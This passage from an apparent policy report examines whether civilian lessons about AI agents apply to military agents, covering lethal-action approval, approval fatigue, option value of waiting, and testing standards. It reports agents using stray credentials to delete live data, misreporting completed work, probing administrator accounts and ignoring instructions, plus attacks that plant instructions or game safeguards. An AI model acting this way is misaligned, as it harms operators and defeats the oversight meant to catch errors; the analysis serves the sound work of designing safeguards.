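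A person must therefore approve each lethal action before the agent takes it, however much of the budget is left. Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an agent should never take an R4 action alone has this effect. The budget would then be useful for the many lesser steps, such as repositioning a drone where an opponent can see it or sending a report to another headquarters. Nobody has tested the scheme in the field, and Sahoo acknowledges that the six measures still need calibrating against real agents.

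### What the safeguards cost

Every safeguard that can stop an agent gives an opponent something to attack. Sahoo calls one version of this "denial of governance". An opponent that cannot shoot down a group of drones might feed them strange data until their control score drops and the rules restrict them. It might plant evidence that a good sensor is compromised, so that the commander resets the drones' beliefs and throws away accurate information. Or it might make healthy drones look faulty, so that the others cut them off. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within an approved range, but this would also make the commander less sure when the drones will stop.

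The safeguards also take up people's attention. In the scenario, each drone must confirm its state with the commander every 15 minutes. If the eight drones report separately, the commander gets 32 reports an hour, about one every two minutes, on top of alerts and corrections. A drone that misses a report may take only reversible actions until it catches up, so a tired commander who wants the drones to keep working has a strong reason to confirm each report without reading it.

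Separate approval for lethal actions can become a routine in the same way. If one proposal in 200 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.5 per cent of the time and may go a whole shift without encountering an error. In Anthropic's data, experienced users of Claude Code drifted towards automatic approval even without the pressure of combat. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers reviewing targets proposed by Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, often spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to check that the target was male. The report relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, and the Israeli military disputed it. If the report is accurate, a person approved every strike, but these reviews caught very few errors.

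If an agent had to request approval only for lethal actions and a few others that nobody can undo, the reviewer could give each request more time. A headquarters could also test its reviewers the way airports test baggage screeners. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a bag to see whether the screener notices. A headquarters could insert false targets and measure how many its reviewers approve. It would need a second, automatic block after the human review to make sure that an approved fake never reached a crew.

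## Which civilian lessons carry over to military agents

Companies usually learn about their agents by letting them work and correcting what goes wrong. This works only when errors can still be corrected, so recoverability affects how people learn about agents as well as how much harm each error does. When errors can't be corrected, a headquarters can still learn by slipping false targets into its reviewers' queue, where mistakes harm nobody.

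### Learning when nobody can repair the error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known defence of trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opposed "trial without error", a rule that nobody may try anything new until someone has shown that it is safe. He distinguished anticipation, which means preventing dangers before they do damage, from resilience, which means coping with them once they have appeared. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy, but he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm.

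Wildavsky's letter *Trial Without Error* (1979) gives two reasons to favor trial and error. Fewer trials produce fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors stay uncorrected. Guarding against every imaginable danger also uses up the resources people need for the dangers nobody imagined. But he called the choice a matter of balance. A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. That exception covers errors like a wrong military strike.

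In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini examined organisations that face the risk of such errors, including air traffic control, a large electricity grid and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. These organisations run dangerous operations at high speed with very few serious accidents. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on the research that followed, explains that they puzzled scholars, who assumed that organisations learn by trial and error, because in these groups "the first error was the last trial". They learned instead from rehearsals, small slips and near misses. Landau and Chisholm (1995) describe a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent every aircraft in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and they commended the seaman.

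Carrier crews benefit from equipment that changes slowly. The Department of War's January strategy calls for the forces to get the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, so a lesson about one model may not hold for its successor.

Economists have worked out a related result for single decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, compared preserving a piece of land with developing it for good. If people will learn more about the land's value later, preserving it now is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests, because both choices stay open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives this from a general inequality:

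E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B])

A and B are the uncertain later benefits of two choices, and E is the average over their possible values. Someone who learns the true values before choosing gets the left-hand side on average, while someone who has to choose without knowing them gets the right-hand side.

Suppose an agent proposes a strike on a building that has a 90% chance of being a weapons store and a 10% chance of being a clinic. In invented units, hitting the store has a value of 100 and hitting the clinic has a value of −800.

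- Striking now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 800 = 10.
- In an hour, a new image will show which building it is, but some of the weapons will have left and the strike will be worth only 80. Waiting for the image is worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 0 = 72.
- If no image comes, a strike an hour later is worth 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 800 = −8, so the commander holds back and gets 0.

An ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours striking at once because the expected benefit is positive, at 10, but waiting for the image raises that benefit by 62. Economists call this gain the quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the increase in expected benefit from waiting. The gain comes entirely from the image, since waiting an hour without new information is worse than striking immediately.

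Delay can also do permanent harm. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) points out that precautions have unrecoverable costs, which must be weighed against the irreversibility of the damage. In his worked example, society gains $87 million by waiting ten years to decide on a $2 billion pollution policy. If the pollutant disappears half as fast, adopting the policy at once is better by $162 million. The better choice in the strike example can also change. If the store would supply an attack that does 70 units of harm during the hour of delay, waiting is worth 0.9 × (80 − 70) = 9, slightly less than striking now. The theory therefore doesn't always favor waiting, and its answer depends on numbers that a commander's staff can only guess.

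Never trying a technology has drawbacks too. In a debate summarised in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, one team called technological inferiority the most dangerous risk and preferred an imperfect strategy now to a perfect one later. The teams disagreed mainly about whether such speed would lead to escalation. Human targeting staffs have long killed civilians by misidentifying them, and armed forces that never try agents will not find out whether an agent could catch an outdated entry like the one at Minab. They can test this safely with an agent that only flags doubtful entries for an analyst, as long as nobody treats an unflagged entry as checked. The agent's mistakes would then only waste some of the analyst's time.

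### Sorting the lessons

| Civilian lesson | Does it hold for military agents? | Invented military example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents guess how far an action reaches | Probably | An agent told to clear expired entries for one sector clears the whole theatre's |
| Agents use credentials they find by chance | Probably | A maintenance agent finds an operations officer's login and reroutes a convoy |
| Agents misreport damage | Probably | An agent reports that every unit got a correction when two did not |
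| Instructions are a weak barrier | Probably | An agent sends a routine status message during radio silence |
| Autonomy should depend on the type of action | Yes, if staff also consider how others will use the result | An agent sorts images alone but needs approval to warn an ally |
| Backups belong beyond the agent's reach | Only for data and networks | The convoy's cargo list survives, but the ambushed convoy does not |
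| Agents do little damage in total | No | Ten thousand harmless reports precede one wrong strike |
| Deploy, watch and fix | Only where staff can reverse the errors | Staff improve a report-writing agent from its mistakes, but cannot do this with live strikes |

### How agents go wrong

Errors such as guessing scope, borrowing credentials and reporting falsely come from the model, its tools and what it can see, none of which changes much when the user is a soldier. Kaya and colleagues describe how an agent at PocketOS hit a credential mismatch while working on a test system, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live data. Military agents will run on much the same commercial models, and military shared folders probably contain forgotten passwords too. Using a larger model may not be enough to fix the problem. In SABER, a benchmark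 Kaya and colleagues cite, every coding model tested took harmful actions at a rate above 54 per cent, with little change between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. The benchmark is designed to provoke harm, so this rate is a poor guide to ordinary work.

Misreporting probably matters more in a headquarters than in a business. A shopkeeper can check whether the shop's website is down, but an officer has to rely on the system's report to know whether a correction reached forty units. Developers could fix part of this problem by reserving a turn for the report, since most of the agents that gave no report in the database trials had run out of turns.

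Kaya and colleagues note that instructions did not stop the agents at Replit, DataTalks.Club or PocketOS. But those cases became famous because the instructions failed, and nobody counts the times an agent obeyed. Instructions probably make errors less likely without making them impossible, and rules of engagement written into an agent's prompt would work the same way. Soldiers break rules too, but armed forces back their rules with training, supervision and courts martial. An opponent can also plant its own instructions in the material an agent reads.

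Some companies already grant autonomy by type of action. Cursor's coding tool lets many commands run because they are on a list of allowed actions or confined to a sandbox, where they cannot affect anything outside. A classifier reviews the commands that need judgement and blocks about 4 per cent of them, after which the agent can often find a safer way. Only about 7 per cent of chats in this mode interrupt the user. These figures show that sorting actions need not overwhelm people with requests, though they don't show how many harmful actions the classifier let through. A military version would have to sort actions differently, because a summary that looks harmless may lead to a strike.

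### What a repair can reach

A backup beyond the agent's reach protects military records for the same reason it protected PocketOS, but war adds two difficulties. An opponent can destroy the copies or cut the link to them, so a forward unit may need its own copy, which the opponent might capture. Every extra copy also gives a spy another place to steal from. Extra copies of maintenance records are clearly worth that risk, but an intelligence officer might rather lose a list of informants than risk its exposure, because the officer could rebuild a lost list from memory or contacts but could not make leaked names secret again.

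Low damage totals from civilian agents do not carry over to military agents, because they count only the harm that remains after recovery. In the database trials, agents destroyed protected records on Cassandra 62 times, and none of these losses was permanent. The lack of permanent loss matters to a shop choosing a database, but someone judging whether similar agents should handle strikes needs to know about the 62 incidents, because they show how often the agents went wrong before any recovery.

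Low harm totals can also reflect low competence. On Kafka, MongoDB and Valkey, the models that Kaya and colleagues tested completed only 8 to 26 per cent of ordinary tasks in the default setup. An agent that gets little done will rarely cause damage, so a low harm count for a weak agent does not show that a stronger one would cause as little harm.

The civilian lesson the Pentagon has adopted most eagerly is to deploy an agent, watch it and fix what goes wrong. Its strategy calls for rapid iteration "where failure accelerates learning", feedback within days, and a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, defence secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as operational risks. This approach is reasonable for agents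 that draft memos, but the strategy sets the same pace for seven projects, including both office agents and Agent Network, whose remit extends to the kill chain.

Slow development has killed people too, which is the best argument for the Pentagon's approach. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. *Machine Failing* partly blames navigation software whose developers had weak ties to the crews who would use it. The article credits repeated revision of the Air Force's Kessel Run software with reducing risk during the 2021 airlift from Kabul. It also cites a study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions come during concept development.

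These findings support revising software often, with its users, before it controls anything dangerous, but not using live strikes to find its faults. Later policy has partly moved in this direction. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, a presidential memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust beyond expected conditions and steerable to the commander's intent, and makes assurance a contract term.

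### Trust formed where mistakes are cheap

Suppose an officer uses an agent to draft 1,000 reports, and 20 contain an error that takes five minutes to correct. The officer has lost 100 minutes and may sensibly stop reading every line. If the officer then moves to a targeting cell where a similar agent also errs 2 per cent of the time, 20 of every 1,000 proposals will be wrong. The officer will expect the right number of errors but will also have learned to treat them as minor, and a strike on the wrong target cannot be undone.

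Civilian users show how a habit of approving an agent's work too readily could form. Claude Code users approve 93 per cent of its requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, and rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The Pentagon's strategy would give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at all classification levels, so many of the people who later review an agent's targets may have formed their habits while reviewing its memos.

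Experience with an agent can also teach caution. An officer who has reviewed a thousand of its reports may have learned exactly where it tends to make mistakes. Soldiers already learn to handle live ammunition differently from blanks, and armed forces could similarly give reviewers a separate qualification for irreversible actions, with no credit for hours spent on paperwork.

### Error rates from software work

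Software engineering was the only field that made up at least a tenth of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent use. Back-office automation came second with 9.1 per cent, according to a summary by Cosmic, a software company, followed by marketing (4.4 per cent), sales (4.3 per cent) and finance (4.0 per cent). Mistakes in code are unusually easy to catch and undo, because programs often fail visibly, developers write automatic tests, and version histories keep the earlier state. There is no such test to show that a military agent has assessed a building wrongly.

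An average error rate across software and other work can mislead when applied to a different mix of work. Suppose, with invented rates, that agents err in 0.5 per cent of software actions and 3 per cent of all others. If half the work is in software, the average is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.75 per cent. In a headquarters where software is only a twentieth of the work, the same agents would average 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 3, or about 2.9 per cent. The civilian average could also overstate the headquarters' error rate, since much staff work may be simpler than programming, but nobody has published the comparison.

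Security benchmarks have a different gap, since they can miss errors that agents make without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared their incident registry with InjecAgent, a widely used test of whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. An attacker triggers all 1,054 of InjecAgent's cases, but nearly a fifth of the registry's events had no attacker. Passing this benchmark would show that a military agent has some resistance to an opponent, but would not test for the errors it makes on its own.

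### The case for fewer military errors

A defender of military agents can reply that armed forces give software less freedom than start-ups do. Classified networks keep data in compartments, officers grant access by role, and Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own. With less access, military agents might do less damage than civilian ones even if they had the same faults.

The database trials partly support this. In 127 trials of one task, agents with limited permissions guessed at administrator accounts, and the databases refused every attempt. But agents on PostgreSQL still lost records through deletions their permissions allowed. Narrow permissions block actions outside an agent's job, so they don't stop an agent whose job is to recommend targets from recommending a wrong one.

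Incident records cannot settle the question. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, real harm occurred in 8 per cent of the cases where a person approved each step and 54 per cent of those with fully autonomous agents. But these are shares of publicised events, and the two groups became public in different ways. Many of the approval cases were researchers' demonstrations that harmed nobody. Kumar and colleagues also could not analyse the agents' permissions because the registry's information on them was too patchy.

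Military agents' permissions may also widen. Under the January strategy, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office can order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose, consistent with security guidelines. Officials who refuse its requests have seven days to justify the refusal. An agent with access to more data can make better recommendations, but it can also expose more data.

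### Evidence that would justify a transfer

Simulated trials could measure error rates in military work without risking lives. They could use the method of the database trials, which separated the damage agents did from the damage that remained after a recovery attempt. A military version would put agents in a simulated headquarters with target lists, supply systems and allied inboxes. It would count separately the errors that staff caught, the errors they could repair, and the errors that could no longer be reversed, because a single average would hide a wrong strike among thousands of good memos.

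Showing that an error is rare takes many trials. If an agent makes no irreversible error in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate under 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If a new model arrived every 30 days, testers would need to run 100 trials a day to meet the weaker standard before the next one. Software can run that many, but trials that include human reviewers would be much harder to fit in. Simulations can also differ from war in important ways. The historian of technology Rebecca Slayton, whom *Machine Failing* cites, has shown that missile defence systems need very different software settings in field tests and in real use.

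Near-miss reports would show which errors the simulations had left out. Public records contain few such reports. Only five of the events without an attacker in Kumar and colleagues' registry did no real harm. Aviation has a better system, in which pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the American aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported promptly. NASA warns that voluntary reports cannot show how often events happen, so they would complement trials, not replace them. An analyst who had passed on a false intelligence report, as in the case of the Chinese ship, would need similar protection to come forward.

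Published detection times would show whether staff find errors while they can still act on them. Kumar and colleagues' coding scheme covers how an event began, what the agent could do and what followed, but not how long the error went unnoticed. The longest times would be more useful than the average, because an error that lasts months can affect hundreds of decisions. Armed forces would object that an opponent could use the figures to learn how long it has to exploit a mistake. They could publish the figures a year late and without naming units, or give current figures to legislators and auditors with security clearances.
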